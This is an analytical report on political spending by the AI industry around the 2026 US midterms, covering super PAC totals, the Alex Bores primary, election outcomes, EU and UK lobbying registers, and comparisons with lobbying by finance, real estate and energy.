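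FEC reports list receipts in Schedule A, payments in Schedule B and independent expenditures in Schedule E, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains. The filings don't include commitments or most spending by nonprofits.

| Figure | Where to find it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Press releases and interviews | Leave out until a filing shows the payment |
| Receipts | Schedule A | Add up, after removing money from affiliates |
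| Transfers between affiliates | Payer's Schedule B, recipient's Schedule A | Record, but don't add |
| Independent expenditures | Schedule E and early notices | Add up, counting each purchase once |
| Nonprofit spending | Mostly undisclosed until the tax return | Keep separate |

Early notices can also cause double counting, because the same purchases appear again in a group's next regular report. A group must file these notices within 48 hours for independent expenditures of $10,000 or more, and within 24 hours for those of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*.

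Transfers between affiliated groups cause the largest errors in fundraising totals. Leading the Future raised $75.1 million and gave its affiliates Think Big and American Mission $20 million each. Together, the two affiliates raised about $750,000 from their first outside donors. Adding the receipts of all three super PACs gives about $115.9 million, but this counts the $40 million in transfers twice, and only $75.9 million came from outside the network.

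"Total spent" can also mislead, because it can include transfers between groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives $24.39 million for Leading the Future up to 31 March 2026, but the super PAC had sent $20 million of that to its two affiliates and had bought no advertising for or against candidates. News reports also attribute $5 million for Build American AI and $3 million for a Florida committee to Leading the Future, but the remaining $4.39 million is too little to cover both. Some of that $8 million may have come from another account, or the reports may have treated a promise as a payment.

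Readers can check the summary page of an FEC report by confirming that opening cash plus receipts, minus payments, equals closing cash. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, reported in its post-election *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) that it had $164.3 million on 15 October. It received $9.9 million and paid out $170.7 million by 23 November, which left $3.5 million.

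### The $125 million announcement

Leading the Future announced it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to a CNBC article reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Its super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the FEC for that period, and The Texas Tribune (2026) also puts the total at just over $50 million. Nearly all of it came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who each gave $12.5 million.

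The gap is $74.7 million. Outside gifts to the two affiliates can explain no more than about $750,000 of it.

Timing explains more of the difference, because the network had probably announced some money before it arrived. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the super PAC another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. By mid-April, Axios reports, the network was claiming more than $140 million, about $15 million above its earlier figure of $125 million, although the super PAC had received $25 million in between. If both announcements counted money in the same way, roughly $10 million of the February gifts was already in the $125 million.

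Even if the $125 million included all of the February money, about $49 million would remain unexplained. A second $25 million gift that Brockman planned and later dropped may account for about half of that. The rest could be other commitments, or gifts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit.

Most of the missing money never reached the super PACs. Citation Needed listed $80.8 million in receipts for the whole network in early December 2026, at least $59 million less than the total announced in April. FEC records can't show how much of the difference went to the nonprofit, Build American AI, and how much donors never paid. The nonprofit's 2025 tax return should help, because it will give the group's total income.

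Other groups have announced more money than they received. Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency committee, launched in September 2025 with "over $100 million committed", according to its press release, which White reproduces in *Tagged #Tech Influence Watch*. It had raised $11 million by the end of March 2026, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*. The Nation reports that Innovation Council Action pledged $100 million for the midterms, which should also be counted as a commitment until records show that the group spent it.

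### What the AI networks raised and spent

The latest published figures for the three main sets of committees are from early December for Leading the Future, mostly late October for Public First, and June for Meta's committees. Post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change the totals for the federal committees.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, $25m; Horowitz, $25m; the Brockmans, $25m | Public First Action, $24.3m; Anthropic employees, $3.2m | Meta |
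| Raised | $75.9m to $80.8m | about $28.6m | at least $65m |
| Spent on candidates | $37.6m | about $23.8m | $1.9m |

Leading the Future's total is a range because Think Big's receipts rose by about $5 million after the summer, and Citation Needed's list of top donors doesn't show where that money came from. It could be a new gift or a transfer from Leading the Future that the tracker didn't remove.

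The tracker also shows no cash remaining, almost certainly because the figure is missing. Stan reports that the network ended the election with just over $20 million. Subtracting this and the $37.6 million in candidate spending from the receipts leaves $18 million to $23 million for everything else, such as staff, consultants and gifts to other groups.

Citation Needed's tracker shows Public First's super PACs spending $23.3 million but raising only $12.9 million, because its record of receipts is incomplete. About $4.3 million of those receipts came from individuals and smaller groups, and the other $8.6 million or so seems to have come from the nonprofit Public First Action. Koltai reads the filings as showing $24.3 million in gifts from Public First Action, which, with the $4.3 million, makes the $28.6 million in the table. The tracker's spending total is also slightly low, because it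 misses about $500,000 that the network spent against a Republican congressman in Colorado.

Citation Needed describes the Public First super PACs as funded mainly by Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic bars Public First Action from spending its donations on elections.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, so the nonprofit has probably raised at least $100 million. Its known election money comes to $26.3 million, including $2 million for Latino Victory Fund. Another $40 million can't be used for elections, and the remaining $34 million or so could have paid for election or non-election work. Counting all $100 million as election spending would make Public First look far larger than Leading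 the Future, although Public First's super PACs spent less.

Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $45 million in American Tech Excellence and $20 million in META California, and describes both as dormant. The spending came from Forge the Future, which works on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which works in Illinois. Committees that spend only on state races generally report to state authorities, so a search of FEC records would miss much of this activity.

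### Reconciling the published totals

The best-known totals measure election money at different stages. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, counts what super PACs spent. Her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a total of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI together, about $170 million of it from crypto. Sledge counts only the $50.7 million that Leading the Future and Public First spent in the primaries.

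| Total | Whose money | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180m | AI companies, executives and investors | Given to super PACs and nonprofits |
| $250m | Crypto and AI super PACs | Spent on federal candidates |
| $79m | AI super PACs | Spent on federal candidates |
| $50.7m | Leading the Future and Public First | Spent in primaries |

Subtracting crypto's $170 million from $250 million leaves about $80 million, close to the $79 million that Stan reports for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future and Public First account for about $61 million of the $79 million. The other $18 million or so came from groups such as Guardrails Alliance, You Can Push Back and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

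Stan also reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, which implies that it spent about $27.6 million on the primaries. Adding Public First's $23.3 million, nearly all of it spent on the primaries, gives $50.9 million, almost exactly Sledge's total.

The $180 million is harder to break down. Leading the Future's $75.9 million, Anthropic's $40 million and the $65 million in Meta's dormant committees add up to $181 million. The match could be a coincidence, but if these three sums do make up the total, more than half of the money was either barred from elections or still unspent in June. The $180 million would then be a good measure of what the industry was prepared to put into politics, but it would overstate what the industry spent on candidates.

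Wider definitions produce larger totals. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* found that 17 groups had raised more than $237 million by June and spent $54 million of it. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* puts political spending by crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies at $294 million, or 57 percent of all corporate spending on the midterms reported at that point. Neither total can be added to the $180 million or the $250 million, because much of the money is the same.

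White warns against adding such figures together. An earlier version of the tracker, in *Tech Influence Watch*, lists $444.8 million in contributions, $351.4 million in committees' accounts and $131.3 million in spending, with the note that these are "the same money at three different stages". Their total, $927.5 million, would therefore count some money more than once.

### The contest over Alex Bores

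The two networks spent 42 percent of their primary money supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Sledge puts the networks' spending on his race at $21.3 million. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.2 million supporting him, and Think Big spent about $8.2 million opposing him.

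Other accounts give totals above $21.3 million. Stan's figures add up to about $23 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The amounts spent against him match, so the totals differ because of the spending for him. Rogelberg includes other super PACs that favour AI safety, and Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) names one that backed Bores, You Can Push Back. $21.3 million is the right figure for comparing the two networks, while $27 million is closer to the total that AI-related groups spent on the race.

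Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

The result is weak evidence of whether the advertising worked. Lasher had been expected to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support him. AI was also a low priority for most voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's.

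The networks may have cared more about the effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First wanted to show that such politicians could count on its support. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) similarly reports the view that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law, but other candidates would notice what happened to him.

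Bores thought the spending helped his cause in one respect. He said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent cautiously after the primaries. It had put $7.4 million into the general election by 26 October, while its network had $34 million in cash at its latest report. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and AI.

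The network spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. It backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Published figures for the AI money behind Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because they come from different dates. The highest figure, from Citation Needed, is also the most recent.

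AI groups did badly in several other close races, as White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports:

- In Maine, Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 supporting Senator Susan Collins, who lost her seat.
- In Michigan, the same group spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers, who lost the Senate race.
- In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary. He lost in November, although the state had redrawn the district to favour his party.
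- In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

Public First had a clear win in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel. The network also spent $263,000 in the Nebraska primary on Senator Pete Ricketts, who kept his seat.

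On 4 November, White counted 12 competitive races with a result, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Of the losing money, $64 million went to the Ohio Senate race, and all of it came from crypto, so the combined totals are weak evidence of how well the AI groups chose their races.

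Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's largest general election bet did fail, but many of Public First's own Republican candidates also lost. In the summer, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, had said in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* that the group's money would help it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, every ally elected from a safe seat counts as a success. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

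Republicans of every kind did badly, so the losses don't necessarily reflect voters' views on AI. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* measures how much of each group's general election money backed winners. The share was 3 percent of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, which supports Republicans for the Senate, and 100 percent of $281.5 million for WinSenate, which supports Democrats. A network that put most of its late money behind Republicans in close races would probably have lost most of those races even if no voter had heard of it.

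Votes on the subject itself are better evidence of hostility to AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan. But those votes concerned local building projects, and people who oppose a data centre may hold any of many views on federal AI law.

### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. One example is Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, whose spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent.

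White's *Election results* separates safe races from competitive ones. It counts a general election race as competitive if it is rated "Toss-up" or "Lean". The favourite has a larger advantage in races rated "Likely" or "Solid".

| Measure of Fairshake's record | Result |
|---|---|
| All races, as Fairshake counted them | 86 of 93 (92%) |
| Races with a clear or likely favourite on its side | 74 of 74 (100%) |
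| Competitive races | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Money spent on winning candidates | about half of $154.5m |

White's figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, too close to Fairshake's for the difference to matter. The 56 percent includes primaries, where Fairshake did better. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races, and spent $58.6 million on those three.

One expensive race can distort the share of money that backed winners. Without Ohio, Fairshake's record would look much better. A fair assessment therefore needs the win rate in competitive races, the share of money behind winners, and the same share for other groups that supported the same party. Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm, had 22 percent of its general election money behind winners, which is poor but well above SLF PAC's 3 percent.

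Even in close races, a high win rate doesn't show that the money caused the wins. PaidForPolitics found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent. The money may have helped some of those candidates, but donors also prefer candidates who look likely to win.

Leading the Future's record of 25 wins in 28 primaries (89 percent), reported in the CNBC article, needs the same treatment. Irwin observed in *What the first AI elections tell us*, after the early primaries, that the network was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own", while Public First was spending where it might change the result. A lower win rate for Public First would therefore partly reflect the greater risks it took. Spending on safe seats can still be rational, since a grateful incumbent on the right committee may be more useful to a company than a newcomer who barely won.

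### The Fairshake model

Fairshake built its reputation in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* traces most of its money to a few donors who gave roughly $40–50 million each: Andreessen, Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. Fairshake spent against critics including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and took credit almost immediately when he lost his seat.

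Leading the Future shared two of those donors but had much less money than Fairshake. According to White, Fairshake carried over $64 million from the 2024 election and added $129 million in new contributions, for a total of $193 million. Leading the Future raised about $80 million. Fairshake spent four times as much on candidates as Leading the Future did.

The carried-over money could also be counted twice. It counts toward what Fairshake could spend in 2026, but the 2024 receipts already include it, so it should not be added again in a total of receipts for both elections.

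Leading the Future also had a harder political task because Public First and its allies spent millions defending the candidates it attacked. Politicians who supported AI safeguards could therefore expect help as well as opposition. In the Bores race, Leading the Future's opponents outspent it by more than two to one.

Fairshake's threat became less credible in 2026, when Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won despite crypto groups spending $64 million to stop him. White argues that much of the network's influence depended on legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to fear it. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, but its campaign against Bores cost far less than Fairshake's against Brown. The $20 million Leading the Future had left after the election would pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

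## Measuring the networks in Brussels and London

The companies that spend money on American elections and lobbying also try to influence AI rules in Europe, where the available records are different. In Brussels, a public register gives rough figures for each company's lobbying budget and staff time. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, also publicly lists its senior officials' meetings. Britain publishes much less about lobbying, so researchers must rely mostly on lists of ministers' meetings and the accounts of charities and companies.

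### The EU Transparency Register

The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, jointly run the Transparency Register. Registration is voluntary, but since December 2024 more than 1,400 Commission officials have been barred from meeting unregistered lobbyists. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may still meet anyone.

Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations in April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47 percent of them and NGOs 27 percent. In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined, compared with hundreds in most earlier years. Kergueno attributes the jump largely to the new access rules, so the jump is poor evidence that lobbying itself grew.

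The financial information depends on the type of organisation:

- A company or trade association gives its spending on EU lobbying in its latest financial year, as a range such as €100,000 to €199,999.
- A lobbying or law firm reports what each client paid it for lobbying.
- An organisation that considers itself non-commercial, such as an NGO or think tank, gives its whole budget and its main funders. Since September 2021 it has not given a lobbying budget.

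Staff time is the best measure for comparing companies and NGOs because both estimate their lobbying staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which LDA reports lack. The FTE figure can differ greatly from a head count. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes a defence industry association with 18 staff who spend between 10 and 50 percent of their time on advocacy. The association declares 2.25 FTEs, which implies an average of 12.5 percent per person, near the bottom of that range.

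Comparing FTEs with declared budgets also helps expose implausible spending figures. The European Biogas Association declared 12 full-time lobbyists on a budget of less than €100,000, or under €8,400 per lobbyist. It also reported paying €156,000 to outside firms, more than its entire lobbying budget.

Organisations supply all the register's data themselves except for Parliament access badges and Commission meetings, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025). LobbyControl, a German nonprofit that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, believes companies often report too little. But when it and its Brussels partner, Corporate Europe Observatory, complained about suspect entries in 2025, reductions and removals made up 95 percent of the resulting €47.7 million in changes. Large companies may still understate their budgets. Nestlé, for example, raised its figure by €850,000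 after the complaint.

### The digital industry's spending

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the digital industry's register entries every two years since 2021. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech spends €100 million every year lobbying EU* gives the first edition's figures, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gives the second's. The third edition was published in October 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) gives its spending totals, TechCentral.ie (2025) gives the number of organisations, and The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* gives the staff figures.

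| Edition | Organisations | Annual spending | Ten biggest spenders | Lobbyists (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | €97m | €32m | – |
| 2023 | 651 | €113m | €40m | 699 |
| 2025 | 733 | €151m | €49m | 890 |

The two groups count entries below €10,000 as €5,000 and otherwise use the lowest figure in each range. They count Meta, for instance, which declares €10 million or more, as €10 million. If the entries are accurate, the true total is therefore higher than €151 million.

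From 2021 to 2025, the number of organisations rose by 20 percent and average spending by 30 percent. The ten biggest spenders account for only €9 million of the €38 million increase since 2023, although campaigners have focused on the largest American companies. The rest of the industry increased its spending by about 40 percent. Some of that growth may come from organisations that were already lobbying and registered only to keep their access to the Commission. At an average of €206,000 each, the net addition of 82 organisations would account for about €17 million, though new registrants probably spend less than the average.

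The €151 million covers lobbying on online content, competition and data protection as well as AI, and includes spending by telecoms companies and chipmakers such as Telefónica and Qualcomm. Commission meetings offer a rough way to estimate AI's share. MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025) reports that AI came up in 58 of the 146 meetings (40 percent) that the Commission held with the five largest American technology companies in the first half of 2025. Applying that share to the lobbying budgets of the ten biggest spenders would give about €20 million. This is probably too high, because a meeting counts in full even if AI came up only briefly.

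### Comparison with other industries

The digital series has no 2026 edition, and the next would be due in 2027. LobbyControl's June 2026 ranking, produced with Corporate Europe Observatory, covers every industry but includes only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million. The two groups excluded 16 of the original 189 entries as implausibly high, leaving 173 with combined spending of €381.75 million.

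| Sector | Organisations declaring at least €1m | Their combined spending |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 23 | €73m |
| Finance | 37 | €66.75m |
| Energy | – | €52m |
| Chemicals and agribusiness | – | €46.5m |
| Business groups covering several sectors | 15 | €32.5m |

Technology outspends finance by only 9 percent, but its spending is more concentrated, averaging €3.2 million per organisation compared with €1.8 million in finance.

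These figures are hard to reconcile with an October 2025 claim, quoted by The Brussels Times, that the ten biggest digital spenders spent three times as much as the ten biggest in finance. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe alone declared €6 million in 2026. Even if the next nine finance groups were only of average size, the finance top ten would have spent about €21 million. The technology top ten can't have spent more than €60 million, because the 13 other technology organisations declared at least €1 million each. The ratio was therefore at most 2.8 to 1. The earlier claim may have been based on older entries or a narrower definition of finance.

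Technology spending in the league table has risen 58 percent since 2020, a larger increase in euros than in any other sector. The method probably overstates this growth somewhat, because the 2020 figure covers only the organisations that were the biggest spenders in 2026. A company that cut its budget from €1.5 million to €800,000 over that period would not appear.

### Registered companies and advocacy groups

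National registers add detail that the EU's lacks. Germany's is mandatory and reports spending in ranges only €10,000 wide. OpenAI spent between €180,001 and €190,000 on lobbying the German parliament and government in 2025, according to its register entry (German Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The company named six lobbyists but put their combined time at a quarter of one full-time job, less than two hours a week each. Most of the money must therefore have gone on something other than their pay, such as outside help or trade association fees.

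OpenAI listed two specific aims: the creation of a German AI safety institute and a "competitive" implementation in Germany of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Google has a much bigger presence. The German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) for Google shows spending of about €1.2 million and 2.55 full-time-equivalent staff in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute joined the German register in January 2022, more than two years before OpenAI, according to the German Bundestag. It is also on the EU register. On the *About us* page of its AI Act website, the institute lists its European priorities as the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons, and says it works closely with leading AI developers when preparing its policy positions.

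Some safety groups in Brussels are very small. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) shows that this American AI governance nonprofit had four lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff, and had held seven high-level meetings with the European Commission. It reported no lobbying budget, as the rules allow.

The main public-interest network is European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers AI as one of 13 topics, which also include spyware and age verification. Counting EDRi's whole budget would therefore overstate its AI work, as it would for the AFL-CIO.

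Two of EDRi's members have different policies on funding. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch group, has thousands of donors and accepts no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The Austrian group epicenter.works accepts some public money, including €20,000 from the City of Vienna's culture department. Its *Transparency Report 2025* counts 2,127 supporting members, but more than half of its listed institutional income, €262,886, came from one funder, Global Impact Ventures. The report also lists €12,500 from EDRi, which a researcher adding up both organisations' accounts could count twice.

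MacRumors reports that four think tanks in Brussels, including Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies, list all five of the largest American technology companies as funders.

### Meetings with the Commission

The Commission's meeting records are more informative than LDA reports. Published notes from a September 2025 meeting with the office of the EU's competition chief show that OpenAI complained of difficulty competing with established companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025) reports that the complaints involved Google, Apple and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

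Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission meetings with lobbyists between December 2024 and late April 2026. That is more than in the previous Commission's five-year term, largely because more officials now have to publish their meetings. NGOs took part in 16 percent of the meetings, though they make up 27 percent of registered organisations.

Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026), as cited by LobbyControl, found that the NGO share of meetings with commissioners' personal staff also fell, from 22 to 16 percent, between the two most recent Commissions. These staff had to publish their meetings in both periods, so the new rules are unlikely to explain the fall.

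Meeting counts can include the same meeting more than once. The five American technology companies attended 43, 36, 35, 29 and 27 Commission meetings in the first half of 2025. Those figures add up to 170, but there were only 146 separate meetings, presumably because several companies attended some of them. The companies also had 232 meetings with MEPs. Reports that they held "more than one" and "three" meetings a day are both correct, because the first covers only Commission meetings and the second also includes those with MEPs.

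The imbalance was greater when the Commission prepared its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to loosen parts of the AI Act and data protection law. LobbyControl found that 114 of the 138 participants in five preparatory workshops were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. It also found that the proposal closely matched the industry's demands. Companies may well have influenced the details, but the Commission already had its own reasons to act. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, its adviser on competitiveness, had singled out the AI Act as a target for deregulation.

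Official records miss informal contact. The Good Lobby's *The fossil fuel lobby machine's playbook* describes an investigation that found that more than 60 percent of fossil fuel lobbyists' visits to Parliament did not match any declared meeting. Technology lobbyists have the same opportunities for informal contact, since 437 of them hold Parliament badges, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

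### What London publishes

The United Kingdom has had a statutory lobbying register since 2015, but only consultant lobbyists have to join it. These are people or firms that clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each department. They list their clients every quarter, but not the subject of their lobbying, the minister they contacted or the fee.

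The UK's register of consultant lobbyists doesn't cover staff who lobby for their own employer, so the policy teams at Google and OpenAI don't appear on it. Consultants don't have to register either if they only contact MPs or junior officials, or draft letters that their clients then send. The register therefore can't show how many people lobby on AI or what they spend.

Government departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a short description of each meeting's purpose. Researchers can use the lists to compare how often ministers met AI companies, charities and unions, but an entry that reads "to discuss AI" could refer to safety testing or to planning permission for a data centre. Unlike the Commission, departments don't routinely publish minutes with these lists.

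Accounts are more useful for measuring advocacy groups. Privacy International, a digital rights group, is registered as both a company and a charity. Its *Report and financial statements* (2025) includes a trustees' report, an auditor's report and a statement of income and spending. Such accounts, like American nonprofits' tax returns, rarely separate AI policy from other work.

An organisation's legal form strongly affects how much outsiders can learn about its finances, as the Ada Lovelace Institute and ControlAI show. The Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study the effects of data and AI on society. The institute is part of the foundation, so its finances appear in the foundation's accounts. Outsiders can identify its main funder, but they need a separate breakdown to find out what the institute spends.

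ControlAI, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, is a nonprofit company, and British companies don't have to name donors in their accounts. Small companies can also leave income and spending out of their public accounts, so donors' own grant lists may contain more information than ControlAI's accounts. The consultant register doesn't record meetings between ministers and either organisation's own staff, even though one is backed by an endowed foundation and the other campaigns with donors' money.

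### Comparing Europe with the United States

| Question | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a company spend on lobbying? | Quarterly total | Annual range | No public figure |
| How much staff time does it use? | Names, but no hours | FTEs | No public figure |
| Whom do its lobbyists meet? | Chambers and agencies | Named officials, often with minutes | Ministers and permanent secretaries |
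| How much of the work concerns AI? | Reports that mention AI | Meeting subjects | Brief meeting descriptions |

A company's total lobbying budget is the easiest figure to compare across the Atlantic. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Meta's American spending in 2025 at $26.3 million. Meta declared at least €10 million (about $11.7 million) in Brussels, so it spent at most 2.2 times as much in the United States. Amazon spent about 1.7 times as much in the United States ($17.9 million) as in Brussels (€9 million). The EU's definition of lobbying is broader and includes indirect work such as commissioning studies, so the gap would probably be wider if both used the same definition.

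The Brussels and American lobbyist counts are not comparable, because the 890 full-time equivalents in Brussels cover one industry's lobbying on every subject, while the 3,570 people in the American count cover lobbying on AI for clients of every kind. The EU's 733 digital organisations and the 1,024 American lobbying clients differ in the same way. A researcher could make a fair comparison by asking the same companies and advocacy groups how many full-time staff they have working on AI policy in each place.

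## Comparing spending with real estate, finance and energy

The National Association of Realtors, the trade association for American estate agents, reported about nine times as much federal lobbying spending in 2025 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet lobbying firms earned almost $130 million that year from clients for whom they reported AI-related work, close to what the whole oil and gas industry spent on lobbying. AI lobbying looks much smaller in the first comparison because it covers only two companies, whereas the second includes hospitals, banks and any other client whose lobbyists reported work on AI.

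### Rules for a fair comparison

Both sides of a comparison should use the same year, the same compiler, the same activity and the same kind of total.

The choice of year matters most for organisations whose spending rises and falls with elections. The Realtors' total fell from $86.3 million in 2024 to $55.3 million in 2025, while the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.5 million to $6.1 million. The Realtors outspent the two companies by 35 to 1 in 2024 and by 9 to 1 in 2025. Comparing the Realtors' 2024 figure with the companies' 2025 figure gives 14 to 1, a ratio that wasn't true in either year.

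Compilers disagree even about total federal lobbying spending. OpenSecrets puts it at $5.08 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026) puts it at $5.3 billion. The gap of more than $200 million exceeds the oil and gas industry's annual lobbying budget. Both compilers use the same LDA reports, but OpenSecrets published its total in late January and Bloomberg Government used reports filed by 27 March, so late and amended reports probably explain part of the gap.

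Rules against double counting may explain more. For each client, LegiList counts either the amount the client reported or the amount its outside firms reported, whichever is larger. This gives a total of $5.33 billion, while adding both amounts would give $6.16 billion.

The totals also have to cover the same kinds of lobbying spending. An industry's total includes spending on in-house lobbyists, but the $130 million for AI covers only fees to outside firms. Fees to outside firms made up about 54 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2025 ($2.84 billion of $5.3 billion).

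Finally, an industry's total lobbying spending should not be compared with the total for an issue. The oil and gas total includes what oil companies and their associations spend on lobbying about any subject, including tax and labour law. An issue total for AI includes spending by clients in every industry, provided their reports mention AI.

### AI as an industry and as an issue

Spending on AI policy is difficult to compare with spending by other industries because AI is both an industry and an issue. Companies such as OpenAI sell AI, but banks and insurers also lobby on how they may use it to assess customers, landlords lobby on software that recommends rents, and utilities lobby on who should pay to supply data centres. "There is no such thing as an AI client," Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government. In her view, every client now has AI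 embedded in its business.

The Realtors' spending, for example, belongs in the real estate total, but it would also appear in any AI total that counts the whole budget of every client that mentions AI. Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* reproduces one of the association's LDA reports, which has 11 issue areas and covers subjects such as investor visas, online notaries and mortgage rules for condominiums. Two of the five items under consumer issues mention AI. One covers discussions with Congress on AI and data privacy, and the other covers contacts with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards.

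Splitting the Realtors' $55.3 million evenly by area and then by item would assign about $2 million to AI, two-thirds of OpenAI's entire lobbying budget. The true figure is probably much lower, because the association's main concerns are housing and tax.

Utilities were on course to spend about $18 million more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2024, an increase three times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent in total. Part of the increase came from AI data centres and part from changes in clean energy policy, but the reports don't show how much was due to each.

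Investors' lobbying can also be counted under both AI and finance. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024, and Bloomberg Government counts that money as AI-related. A database that sorts clients by industry would probably put a venture capital firm under securities and investment. Because of these overlaps, adding the AI-related fees to the totals for finance, real estate or energy would not give a reliable combined figure.

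### Lobbying totals for 2025

The table lists the three AI measures below the older industries. For finance and energy, it lists the whole sector first and then its parts. The names are not indented because indentation would suggest that the categories are more precise than they are.

| Who spent the money | 2024 | 2025 | Change | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal lobbying | $4.4bn to $4.6bn | $5.1bn to $5.3bn | 14% to 16% | $4.33bn by September |
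| Finance, insurance and real estate | – | $711m | – | – |
| Securities and investment | about $155m | $195m | +26% | – |
| Banking, insurance and other finance | – | about $390m | – | – |
| Real estate | more than $150m | about $124m | about −17% | – |
| National Association of Realtors | $86.3m | $55.3m | −36% | – |
| Energy and natural resources | $435m | about $480m | about +10% | – |
| Oil and gas | more than $150m | about $142m | about −5% | – |
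| Electric utilities | $132m | about $150m | +14% | – |
| Renewable energy | $63.7m | about $80m | about +26% | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.5m | $6.1m | +146% | $5.75m by June |
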